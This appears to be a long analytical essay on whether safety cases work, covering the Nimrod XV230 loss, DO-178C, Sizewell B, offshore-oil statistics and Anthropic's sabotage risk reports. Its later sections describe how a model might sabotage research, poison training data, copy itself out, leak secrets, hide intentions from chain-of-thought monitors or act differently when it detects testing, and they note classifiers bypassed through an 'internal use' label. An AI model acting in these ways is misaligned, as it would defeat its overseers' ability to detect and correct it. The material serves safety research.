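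The open hazards are an unusual example of early stopping because BAE had no argument that H73 was safe, whereas Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer will stop testing once it has a compelling argument. The format of the safety case worked as its defenders say it should, because the list showed H73 with no risk rating beside it. Everyone who signed off the work could have seen the gap by reading the reports.

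The evidence that safety cases divert effort from managing safety is mixed. Human Factors 101 reports that the safety case took resources away from managing safety, and that consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, which could have paid for inspections. But Haddon-Cave's account of the project team mostly suggests the opposite, that cost-cutting took managers' time away from the safety case. Without the case, they might have spent more time cutting costs.

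Haddon-Cave used "paper safety" to describe a wider culture in which documents, coloured diagrams and presentations replaced attention to real dangers. He found that the ministry routinely paid consultants to write safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen. Some of these cases were bulky partly to justify the invoice, and secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared a few. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. One former inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

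Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, under the name "risk cases", and has called them invaluable when used properly. He concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of XV230. That is plausible, since H73 was already on the list, but it is a judgement about what different people would have done. The design flaws had survived about 30 years of other safety procedures before BAE began the safety case, so the case did not create the danger. It did give people a new reason to believe that someone had dealt with it.

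The Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up in 2010 after the Review, still required safety cases, but its audits later found that people in military aviation poorly understood what a robust one involved. Too often, the case was "simply a repository" of evidence, with no argument connecting it to a claim of safety. Kelly had complained in 2003 about this fault, which is the opposite of letting an argument displace evidence.

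### Civil aviation's standard for software

The Military Aviation Authority says that commercial aviation also uses the principles of a safety case, but the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, and no one has to write a single case for the whole. The Authority thinks this works because airlines operate in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood setting, whereas military aircraft do more varied and more dangerous work.

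Software for airliners is further still from the safety-case model, because companies mostly certify it by following a standard, DO-178C. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes how the standard works and why it might be effective. The paper deals mainly with the 1992 version, DO-178B, but DO-178C, issued in 2012, largely adds supplements to it.

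Engineers first work out how serious a software failure could be. If a failure could prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, the software is Level A and has to meet 66 objectives. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has to meet 28. The objectives require work such as reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement to the code that implements it. The company has some choice of method, but people independent of the development team must do some of this work.

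A fixed list makes it harder for a company to search selectively or stop early. The company must produce the same kinds of evidence whatever it hopes to find, and it cannot stop after 40 objectives just because the results look convincing. This only works if the list is right and someone enforces it. In the United States, company engineers approved by the regulator do much of the enforcing. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but notes that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

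The results have been good. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error. But he also described incidents with serious flaws, and his earlier talk, *Safety Cases for Certification* (2008), gives an example. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on the way from Hong Kong to London, and the crew found that some fuel tanks were critically low. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier took control but could not send commands. The backup systems did not take over because the computers had not indicated that both had failed.

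Rushby concluded from incident reports and industry experience that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B is good at establishing that code meets its requirements. But the requirements depend on an earlier analysis of the whole aircraft, and mistakes can enter between that analysis and the requirements. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 fit this pattern. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor, as its design allowed.

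### The safety case nobody wrote down

Rushby argues that all certification depends on claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. Under DO-178B, regulations supply the claims and the standard lists the evidence, but the argument is missing. The committee that wrote the standard must have had reasons for thinking that this evidence would make software safe enough. Rushby therefore sees its debates as building a generic safety case for aircraft software, which the committee never wrote down.

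One objective for Level A software shows why the omission matters. Engineers must write tests based on the requirements, then measure whether those tests thoroughly exercise the decisions in the code. Rushby identifies two less obvious purposes besides thorough testing. The tests can reach nearly every branch of the code only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code, so companies have to write detailed requirements. The objective also reveals code that seems to serve no requirement and might do something unexpected in flight.

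Suppose a company wants to replace these tests with a mathematical proof that the code is correct. The proof might be better at finding errors but provide neither of the tests' other benefits. The rules let a company use another method if it satisfies the "intent" of an objective, but for most objectives nobody has stated the intent. Without that statement, the regulator could reject a good method because it is not a test, or unknowingly accept one that removes a protection.

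The same problem arises when the system itself is new. A standard based on past aircraft may require too much work on some parts of an unfamiliar design and too little on others. Because the standard's argument is unwritten, people may not notice where it has stopped applying. A company could meet every objective and get a certificate for a dangerous system. Updating the standard helps, but DO-178C took more than five years to write.

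Rushby does not conclude that individual safety cases would be safer than standards. People writing a standard can draw on the experience of a whole industry, whereas a single safety case may have had only a few authors and reviewers. He cites the Nimrod aircraft's safety case as a reason for concern. He would prefer a standard that includes the argument for the evidence it requires. Companies could then keep the shared list of evidence, and regulators could see when a new technology had undermined the reasons for it.

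Rushby suggests that part of aviation's good record may also come from conditions outside the standard. Investigators study every accident and incident, airliners resemble one another, and the few companies that build their systems mostly have long experience. If so, an industry that copied the standard's list of objectives without these conditions would get less protection from it.

### Perfect software and imperfect software

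DO-178B presents another puzzle. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely rare, but the objectives are about whether the software is correct, and more dangerous software simply has to meet more of them. Rushby connects correctness to failure rates with a formula:

P(software fails) ≤ P(it is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

"Perfect" here means the software would never cause a safety failure, however long people used it. In this simplified form, the formula applies to software that must respond to occasional demands, as an emergency shutdown system does.

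Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the formula's second probability to 1 and rely on the standard to make imperfection unlikely. Nuclear regulators instead assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first probability to 1 and require enough random testing to show, typically, that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

On aviation's assumption, a failure rate below one in a billion would mean that DO-178B left less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the software was imperfect. Rushby doubts that any standard is that good. Judging by known incidents, he thinks recent software may fail about once in ten million hours, or worse. Aircraft also go through huge amounts of testing as complete systems, for which developers take no credit under the standard. If this testing shows that imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000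 times, the standard may leave about a one-in-10,000 chance of imperfection. These rough figures suggest that ordinary testing contributes much more to safety than the paperwork reflects.

The nuclear approach is less ambitious and easier to check. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the software fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. Rushby notes that if regulators also accepted a 90% chance that the software was perfect, testing would only have to support a claim of one in 100, which would take about 300 demands. This reduction in testing would depend on whether anyone could justify the 90% figure.

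### Two legs at Sizewell B

The designers of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, chose a computer-based system to shut down the reactor when instruments indicate danger. Britain's nuclear inspectorate required a two-part safety case for the software, with one part about the quality of its production and the other about independent checking, because it would not accept the software based on its developers' work alone.

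The production leg required the operator to show that the developers had followed good engineering practice from the specification to the finished program. The independent leg required people outside the development team to examine the product itself. They analysed the source code without running it, and compared it with the compiled code to check that compilation had not introduced errors. Testers also put the finished system through simulated emergencies. Less was required of the computers because there was a separate protection system that did not depend on software.

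The independent leg probably produced evidence that would not have existed otherwise. A supplier that has already reviewed and tested its own program has little commercial reason to pay outsiders to check it again. The inspectorate's demand also guarded against stopping early, because a good account of the production process could not replace the independent leg. BAE's handover of the Nimrod case might have gone differently if someone had been required to examine the aircraft as well as the file.

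It is harder to say how much credit the safety case deserves. A regulator could write the same independent checks into a fixed standard, and DO-178B already requires independence for some of its objectives. The inspectorate's power to withhold approval may have mattered more than the form of the document. But an explicit argument does help people choose the checks. Rushby warns against "nervous demands for more and more" evidence when nobody has explained what each item adds. At Sizewell B, comparing the compiled code with the source code could reveal errors introduced in compilation, which reviewing the source code could not. Neither leg of the argument would necessarily catch a mistake in the specification both relied on, the weakness that Littlewood and Wright later modelled.

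### What carries over to AI

Rushby says a new generation of airliners arrives every 10 or 20 years, which gives a standards committee time to learn from one generation before the next. AI changes faster. The kind of hacking exercise that Goemans and colleagues recommended in 2024 was too easy for OpenAI's models by September 2026, so a standard that took five years to write could have been out of date before anyone used it. Rapid change favours explicit arguments, because a developer that has stated why a test matters can tell when the reason no longer holds. It also leaves safety-case authors with less experience to draw on and reviewers with fewer good examples to compare a new case with.

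Aviation can also base its targets on a long operating history. According to one explanation, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from the record of the previous generation of airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about 10% of those accidents, and dividing that risk among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures gives a target of one per billion flight hours for each. AI developers have no comparable accident rate for catastrophes and no agreed list of possible catastrophic failures. A growing number of AI models have not caused a catastrophe. A developer that treated this as strong evidence that its next model is safe would be repeating the "safe anyway" mistake, with a much shorter record than the Nimrod's and a bigger change in the design.

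The physics of the Nimrod fire was simple. Any engineer who knew that fuel could reach a 400-degree pipe would have recognised the danger, and could have checked the insulation by looking at it. Sizewell B's protection system had a similarly narrow job, so testers could work out what its instruments would read in an emergency. A general-purpose model receives requests that nobody has anticipated, and no inspection yet shows reliably how it will respond. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that a fuel coupling doesn't pose. Nuclear-style testing could still work for a narrow part of an AI system, such as a switch that shuts a model down, but it can't establish that the model as a whole is safe.

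Many of the Nimrod lessons do not depend on physics, and those carry over best to AI. A reviewer who doesn't understand how a model works can still count the hazards its developer has left open. The reviewer can also check that every safeguard in the safety case exists and is running in the released version. That check would have shown that the Nimrod lacked the fire suppression its safety case described. AI developers should find such checks easier than BAE did, because they usually operate the models they build and can consult their logs and staff. They lose much of that advantage when they publish a model's files for others to run.

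Frontier AI's approval process is closer to the Nimrod's than to Sizewell B's. The Nimrod project team accepted the safety case for a fleet that it was also responsible for keeping in service during two wars. Similarly, OpenAI both wrote the argument for releasing Astra and decided to release it. At Sizewell B, the inspectorate could require the operator to add another leg to its safety argument, because the reactor could not run without approval.

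## Whether safety cases reduce accidents: offshore oil and the research

Requiring safety cases should lead to fewer accidents than other rules would if the cases expose missing evidence, and to more if they make people worse at finding danger. Offshore oil became the main test of this after 2010, when a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge spill.

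### The dispute after Deepwater Horizon

Hopkins recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the presidential commission on the disaster heard about the defects of America's prescriptive offshore rules and recommended something closer to the North Sea's safety cases. Leveson advised the commission and helped write its report. In the *NYTimes* mailing-list thread, she recalled that many people then thought safety cases would solve all the industry's problems. After reading everything she could find about them, she wrote a paper against adopting them in the United States.

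Leveson's paper also stated that some industries with safety cases, "such as offshore oil exploration and production", had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, who was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its own investigation of the disaster, replied that Leveson had given no source and that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support the statement. He quoted no rates either, and the British statistics he linked to began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect.

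Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times the North Sea's, although the North Sea is a harsher place to work. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011) made the more cautious claim that offshore work under other kinds of regulation appeared safer "by some metrics".

The choice of metric matters a great deal. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, reproduced three years of figures from a trade association of drilling contractors. Added up, they give the following comparison:

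| 2007–2009 | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| All recorded incidents per million hours | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Lost-time incidents per 200,000 hours (2007, 2008, 2009) | 0.28, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.41, 0.27, 0.30 |

The death rate in American waters was nearly five times the European rate, much as Reilly said, but the comparison is based on six deaths. If the two regions had been equally dangerous, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance of at least five of the six deaths happening in American waters. Incidents that kept someone off work were more common in Europe in all three years.

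Companies supplied these figures voluntarily and nobody audited them. In Steinzor's table, the American incidents for 2008 add up to 241, but the stated total is 237. "European waters" also includes the waters of countries whose rules differ from Britain's.

### What the accident rates leave out

Reporting rules may explain part of the difference. An incident counts as "lost-time" if a doctor or other health professional recommends days off, so European workers could have a higher rate simply because their doctors recommend time off more readily. Rules about which deaths to count matter even more. Hazards, a British campaign magazine, pointed out that official figures released in December 2010 excluded 17 people who died in "offshore related travel incidents". Workers have to travel to reach a platform, and including those deaths would make the North Sea look much more dangerous.

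Comparing industries is also difficult because governments tend to require safety cases where the hazards are already severe, so higher accident rates in those industries would not show that safety cases make them less safe. Leveson's paper also compared safety cases with the US Navy's safety programme for nuclear submarines. Wilkinson objected that one organisation runs the submarines and has only a few classes of them, while many companies run oil platforms that are nearly all different. Detailed rules are easier to write for a fleet like the Navy's.

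A comparison over time is biased the other way, in favour of safety cases. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, the British regulations were a response to a disaster that had killed 167 people, and took effect on 31 May 1993. Disasters on that scale are rare, so accidents would probably have looked less frequent afterwards whatever the government did.

Supporters of safety cases noted in 2011 that the British sector had had no major catastrophe since Piper Alpha. The sector had one disaster of that size in the 28 years from 1965 to 1993. If that was the underlying rate and safety cases did not change it, there was still about a 53% chance of no such disaster in the next 18 years.

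Studying ordinary injuries would give researchers more data, because they happen more often than disasters, but they are a poor guide to disasters. Wilkinson and Steinzor agree on this, although they disagree about much else. A company can stop its workers slipping on oily decks without improving its control of high-pressure gas.

### Fewer leaks, but for unclear reasons

Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure because they are common and can start a disaster, as one did on Piper Alpha. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied leaks on British offshore installations from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by about 3% a year, or about 40% over the whole period. They think the fall reflects the efforts of companies and the regulator under the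 safety case regime.

The study cannot show that the regime caused the fall in leaks. Its data start after the regulations did, so leaks may already have been declining before them, and it includes no country without safety cases. When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price to their model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. They also had no figures for what each company spent on maintenance.

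The timing raises further doubts. In separate estimates for each year, the leak rate in 2004 was about the same as in 1995, but it was 26% lower by 2006 and about 40% lower from 2008 to 2010. If safety cases caused that drop, they took more than ten years to have an effect. An inspection campaign in the mid-2000s would fit the dates better. However, the same model's estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which is hard to believe, so the yearly estimates may not be reliable enough to support either explanation.

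### How many inspectors a safety case needs

Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed bringing safety cases to America partly because the regulator had too few inspectors to check them. It had 55 for about 3,500 offshore facilities, or one for every 63. *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) gave a similar American figure of one inspector for every 56 facilities, and put Britain's at about one for every three. To match Britain's ratio, the United States would have needed nearly 1,200 inspectors. Steinzor did not expect Congress to pay for them, and thought safety cases would be an expensive distraction without them.

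Britain had the inspectors, but its platforms still had serious faults. HSE inspected 100 installations because it was worried about ageing equipment, and reported in 2007 that the physical plant was in "poor" condition at more than half of them. Crews may have to shelter from a fire or gas leak in a sealed compartment. The ventilation systems meant to keep gas out of these compartments failed to some degree in 64% of tests.

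The inspectors also found that managers relied too much on written risk assessments to compensate for equipment in bad repair. This is more direct evidence of displacement than the accident rates, because a manager who can justify in writing the use of a worn-out system has less reason to repair it. But a company under prescriptive rules might also put off repairs, and Steinzor had no similar audit of American platforms to compare with this one. The audit also shows that a well-staffed regulator can find faults by testing equipment, as HSE did, rather than by reading safety cases.

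Steinzor also points out that BP had worked under the British system for years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and asks why it did not bring its safety habits to the Gulf. One possible answer follows from her own argument. If good habits depend on a regulator that can challenge the company, BP might well have behaved differently where the regulator was weak.

Some of Steinzor's other objections are to features that a government could change while keeping safety cases. British guidance sets the maximum tolerable risk of death for a worker at one in 1,000 per year, which she considers too high. A regulator could set a stricter limit. British offshore safety cases are also confidential, and only the company, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative may read one in full. A government could require publication, which would also make it easier for researchers to study whether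 safety cases work.

### What users and reviewers report

Wilkinson complained that Leveson had paid too little attention to a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, a consultancy. The review found good support for the view that the British regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically. That fits the theory that writing a safety case exposes gaps, but the review was about perceived benefits and disadvantages, and people can feel they understand a system better without having made it safer.

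In their six-industry review, Sujan and colleagues looked for stronger evidence. Experts on each industry reviewed its literature between January and March 2011, two others checked each review, and the results were discussed at a workshop. The review found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted safety cases because it seemed sensible to write the reasoning down. Rapid reviews can miss studies, but two of the team, Habli and Kelly, had done much to develop safety cases, so they had little reason to overlook evidence in their favor.

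Sujan and colleagues could not isolate the cause even where safety improved. Serious train accidents in Britain continued to decline through privatisation. Safety cases may have helped sustain the decline, or it may have continued without them. Another review of British rules, this time for major chemical hazards, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents.

NASA paid for a broader study of assurance cases, the wider category that includes safety cases. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve examples of their use, and a second report in 2017 identified seven claims about their benefits. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list the claims and note that they rest entirely on published literature, little of it systematic, and on what people said in interviews. According to the claims, assurance cases:

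- succeed where they are suitable;
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
- allocate responsibility better;
- organise information better;
- cope with modern certification problems;
- offer an efficient route to certification;
- provide a practical way to show due diligence.

None of the seven is a claim that assurance cases prevent accidents. The first comes closest, but someone could explain away any failure by saying the method was unsuitable. The second matters most to the dispute about evidence, because a more comprehensive case should leave fewer dangers unexamined. To test it, researchers would need to know which dangers existed.

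For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people with experience of safety-critical software for interviews, and nine agreed. The nine included developers, safety analysts, academics and two assessors from an American federal agency. Afterwards, participants rated the importance of each benefit and problem of assurance cases from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the benefits are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven people answered.

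Three of the nine interviewees thought that writing an assurance case made their thinking about safety more rigorous. One safety analyst said that it made people notice an assumption and ask, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" Some participants worried that manufacturers could use the method's flexibility to leave out inconvenient aspects of safety. The interviews make both sides' theories more plausible, but they can't show which effect is more common, because the sample was nine volunteers recruited through personal contacts and industry events.

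The alternatives to safety cases have not been tested much better. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, although aviation software has a good record. Someone who rejects safety cases for lack of evidence would therefore have to apply the same test to prescriptive rules.

### Outcomes and the behaviour behind them

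Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, but they call the evidence for their value "poor" and warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy. They think more accident statistics would not be enough, and they want researchers to distinguish theories about whether an outcome changes from theories about how a practice changes behaviour.

An outcome theory might predict that platforms with safety cases have fewer leaks, while a theory about behaviour would describe the steps that lead from the safety case to fewer leaks. For example, an engineer writing the case notices that nobody has checked a valve and asks for a test, the test reveals a fault, and a manager pays to repair it. Researchers can look for each of these steps without waiting for a disaster. They can also find out which step fails, for instance if engineers find many faults but managers repair few of them.

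Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, had already tried to make the claims easier to test. Each hypothesis is that one kind of argument gives some person more of a certain benefit than an alternative would. For example, one might be that a safety case gives a company's board more warnings of danger than a risk report does. Habli and colleagues find these hypotheses useful but object that they do not fit together into a single explanation. The hypotheses also leave out the kind of system and the setting, both of which could affect whether the benefit appears.

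Habli and colleagues illustrate this with software for aircraft. A company could write a structured safety case, keep a detailed hazard log or follow the DO-178C standard. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to assess how well the engineers understood how software could contribute to an accident, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to wheel brakes on an ordinary airliner, but might reduce incidents with an unmanned aircraft that steers itself on the ground. This is still only a hypothesis, but if it is right, safety cases could be more useful for AI than their record with familiar technology suggests.

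Habli and colleagues also reject the usual starting assumption that a practice has no effect, because a safety case at least costs money that the company could have spent on other safety work. They recommend comparing rival theories, including some in which safety cases do harm. A study might also reveal a condition that neither side had stated. For example, safety cases might help only when their authors expect the regulator to examine them closely.

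### An experiment on displacement

Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay for the same engineering work twice just to compare two methods. But AI models are much easier to duplicate than aircraft. A developer could give many teams identical copies of one model, the same tools and the same amount of time, and randomly assign each team to write either a safety case or a risk report.

Before the teams started, the researchers would plant faults. They might train the model to give dangerous help when asked in a rare language, or to do worse on tasks that look like tests. They could also set a monitor to skip some conversations but state in the documentation that it covers them all, much as the Nimrod was said to have fire suppression that it lacked. Some of the faults should be in areas the teams' instructions do not mention, so that the teams have to think of them unprompted.

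The researchers would count the faults each team found separately from those it reported, because a team might find a problem and not report it. They would use test logs and timesheets to help determine whether selective search, early stopping or diverted effort explained any difference between the groups.

A third group could test the model without writing a formal document, to show how much testing time each kind of document takes up. Another could try the method from Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, which tells authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe. If that group found as many faults as the teams writing risk reports, and the ordinary safety-case teams found fewer, the problem would lie in how people usually write safety cases rather than in arguing for safety at all.

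The teams would also need a reason to want the model released, such as a bonus for every release, or the experiment would leave out the pressure that worries Greenblatt. For half the teams in each group, an independent reviewer could reject the document and stop the release, while for the other half the release would go ahead whatever the document said. If safety cases led teams to find fewer faults, but only when nobody could stop the release, a developer would do better to strengthen its reviewer than to change the document.

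Such an experiment would need a lot of teams. Suppose that there are ten planted faults and that the number a team finds has a standard deviation of two. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams needed in each is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The researchers would need about 64 teams in each group to detect an average difference of one fault, and 16 to detect a difference of two. A small trial that found no difference could therefore have missed a fairly large effect. AI agents could replace some of the human teams at a lower cost, but they have no careers to protect, so the results might not apply to employees.

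Habli and colleagues expect observational studies to be more practical than experiments. A developer could begin with one, since its logs may already record when staff ran each test and finished each draft. A researcher could check whether testing slowed more after a draft safety case than after a draft risk report. Without random assignment, the researcher would have to rule out other explanations for a difference, such as an approaching release date.

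## What Anthropic found when it wrote such documents for real models

Anthropic's documents are the closest thing yet to the observational study that Habli and colleagues recommend. Since 2025, the company has published several arguments about the danger from models it was already using. Outsiders reviewed some of these arguments, and events in 2026 tested some of the claims in them.

The first of these documents dealt with misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would be little help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. It switched on stronger protections called ASL-3 safeguards and published a report explaining them. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Making these work involved much of the company. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into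 production systems, other staff had to rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and partners running the models on their own platforms had to use the same classifiers.

Even an excellent classifier cannot block a conversation that never passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats went unfiltered for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the chats involved about 50,000 people and bypassed the filters because they were labelled "internal use". Anthropic changed its February rating of the biological risk from "very low" to "low". Someone had to check where the classifiers were running to find this gap, because attacking them with cleverer prompts would not have revealed it.

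### A safety case under another name

In October 2025, Anthropic published a 60-page report on a different danger, that its Claude Opus 4 model might commit "sabotage". Anthropic (2025) defines this as actions the model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was a pilot that Anthropic's policy did not yet require for a model as weak as Opus 4, so no decision depended on it.

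*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk by the lead author of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes the report as the first document from a frontier developer that one could reasonably call a safety case for this kind of risk. Bowman preferred the term "risk report" because in other fields "safety case" implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics. The report gives another reason for the term, which is that it describes the level of risk found and does not claim to have met a level fixed in advance.

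In practice the difference was small. In the introduction, Anthropic sets out to argue that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of sabotage. This is what Leveson and Greenblatt warn against, so Anthropic's experience is evidence about whether arguing this way stops people from finding problems.

### Why three large claims became dozens of small ones

Anthropic had planned to argue separately that Opus 4 was incapable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. These are the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. The plan was attractive because each argument would back up the others, provided they did not share a flaw.

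None of the arguments was strong enough when the team tried to apply it to a real model. Bowman found the inability argument "pretty dubious" for simple kinds of sabotage, because an unmonitored model can already do a fair amount of harm. The argument from good intentions almost worked. Bowman was convinced that the model had no hidden hostile plan, but could not rule out that some unusual context would make it act out of character and do damage in that one conversation. For control, Anthropic knew what a good argument would require but had not built all the necessary systems. Bowman thought no other frontier developer had either, partly because closer monitoring conflicts with users' privacy.

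The three arguments were not independent. Anthropic trusted its fairly simple monitoring and its tests of the model's intentions largely because Opus 4 was bad at deception. A more capable model could undermine all three at once, and Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of its grounds for reassurance became much weaker.

The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe. Each is an early step, such as a model stealing a copy of itself, that could make a later disaster possible. The authors defended a few dozen small claims about the model and its safeguards, then spent a couple of pages on each pathway explaining how the claims combined to make the risk low. Anthropic rated how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave:

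| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Reassurance from the model's apparent goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety experiments | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding security flaws in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Some, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |
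| Leaking the company's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and running independently | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Many, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |

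Monitoring is strong in only one row, so a control argument could not have supported the whole conclusion. Evidence about the model's limits helps most where the sabotage would be complex. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. In one test, it had to carry out a secret task alongside an innocent one, and it could not avoid mentioning the secret task whenever it reasoned in writing. Evidence about the model's goals helps most where sabotage would require many separate actions, because a model would need a persistent reason to carry them all out.

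A leak requires neither skill nor persistence, and Anthropic said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out. It ran 11 invented scenarios ten times each, in which Opus 4 found apparent proof of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and the model never leaked anything. By the 3/n rule, 110 trials without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of up to about 2.7%, and allowing for the repeated scenarios would raise that limit. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not decisively rule out a rare act that takes only one conversation.

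From February 2026, Anthropic's reports listed eight pathways and no longer included leaks, the pathway on which the company's evidence was weakest. There is a case for leaving leaks out, because they are the pathway furthest from a direct catastrophe, but someone who read only the later reports would not know about the omission or the weak evidence.

### What the authors found by asking

Bowman says most of the work was gathering information. The team would imagine the model doing something strange, then ask who would see it, whom they would tell, whether an automated system would alert anyone, and how quickly that person would respond. Answering these questions took conversations with hundreds of people.

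Anthropic's team discovered a problem with file permissions, the settings that control who can read or change a file. Nobody had been tracking it, but the arguments about two or three of the pathways depended on it. The team also realised that a method for examining a model's internal workings, which Anthropic had not prioritised, could make part of the argument much stronger. Anthropic had already spent more than two years on safety cases for misalignment, including detailed exercises about hypothetical future models. Bowman says that working with a model in use changed the team's focus dramatically, because they had to establish which security systems actually existed.

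Defenders of safety cases predict this effect. The authors wanted to reach a reassuring conclusion, wrote down what it depended on, and found a weakness. They also asked the people who worked with the system, which those who wrote the Nimrod safety case failed to do. Bowman does not say how serious the permissions problem was or whether anyone fixed it, and an ordinary security audit might have found it with less effort.

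Researchers could also test the report's assumptions. Anthropic had cited its alignment audits, in which investigators look for bad behaviour before a release, as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained three versions of a model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, to see whether the audits would expose them. The sabotage was overt, however, so even catching all three would not show that the audits could detect subtle sabotage.

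The pilot took a lot of effort over about six months, but most of it went into questioning staff, so it is weak evidence that writing displaces investigation. Delay was the more obvious problem. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, stopped collecting evidence for the report on 20 August and published it on 28 October, so the report could not have influenced the release. By then, Anthropic had also released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover, and had seen warning signs that these models could tell when they were being tested.

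### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

Anthropic asked two groups to review the pilot. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team had the same information as the authors, checked the facts and repeated much of the analysis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had no financial relationship with Anthropic, saw an unredacted version and could question staff. Both groups agreed with the conclusion but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence, and the internal team also objected to some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticism.

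METR also uncovered a factual mistake. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, some of them about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said its training had put negligible pressure on this text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

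The correction affected an important part of the argument. Anthropic's monitors look for bad intentions in the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may stop doing so. METR thought Opus 4 could hide a simple goal in this way. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but leaving an intention out of the chain of thought may not be a complex task.

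For the same reason, METR doubted that Anthropic could rule out the possibility that the model had recognised its alignment tests and behaved better in them. It also complained that Anthropic had not shown why sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be difficult, since the difficulty would depend on the company's precautions. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and resembled earlier models. During the review, METR's list of problems fell from 23 to 12, three of which it considered significant.

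METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, because the absence of worrying observations is convincing only if someone has looked for them.

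### From a pilot to a regular report

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it and found the reasoning weak in several places. Its main disagreement, a familiar one, was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results.

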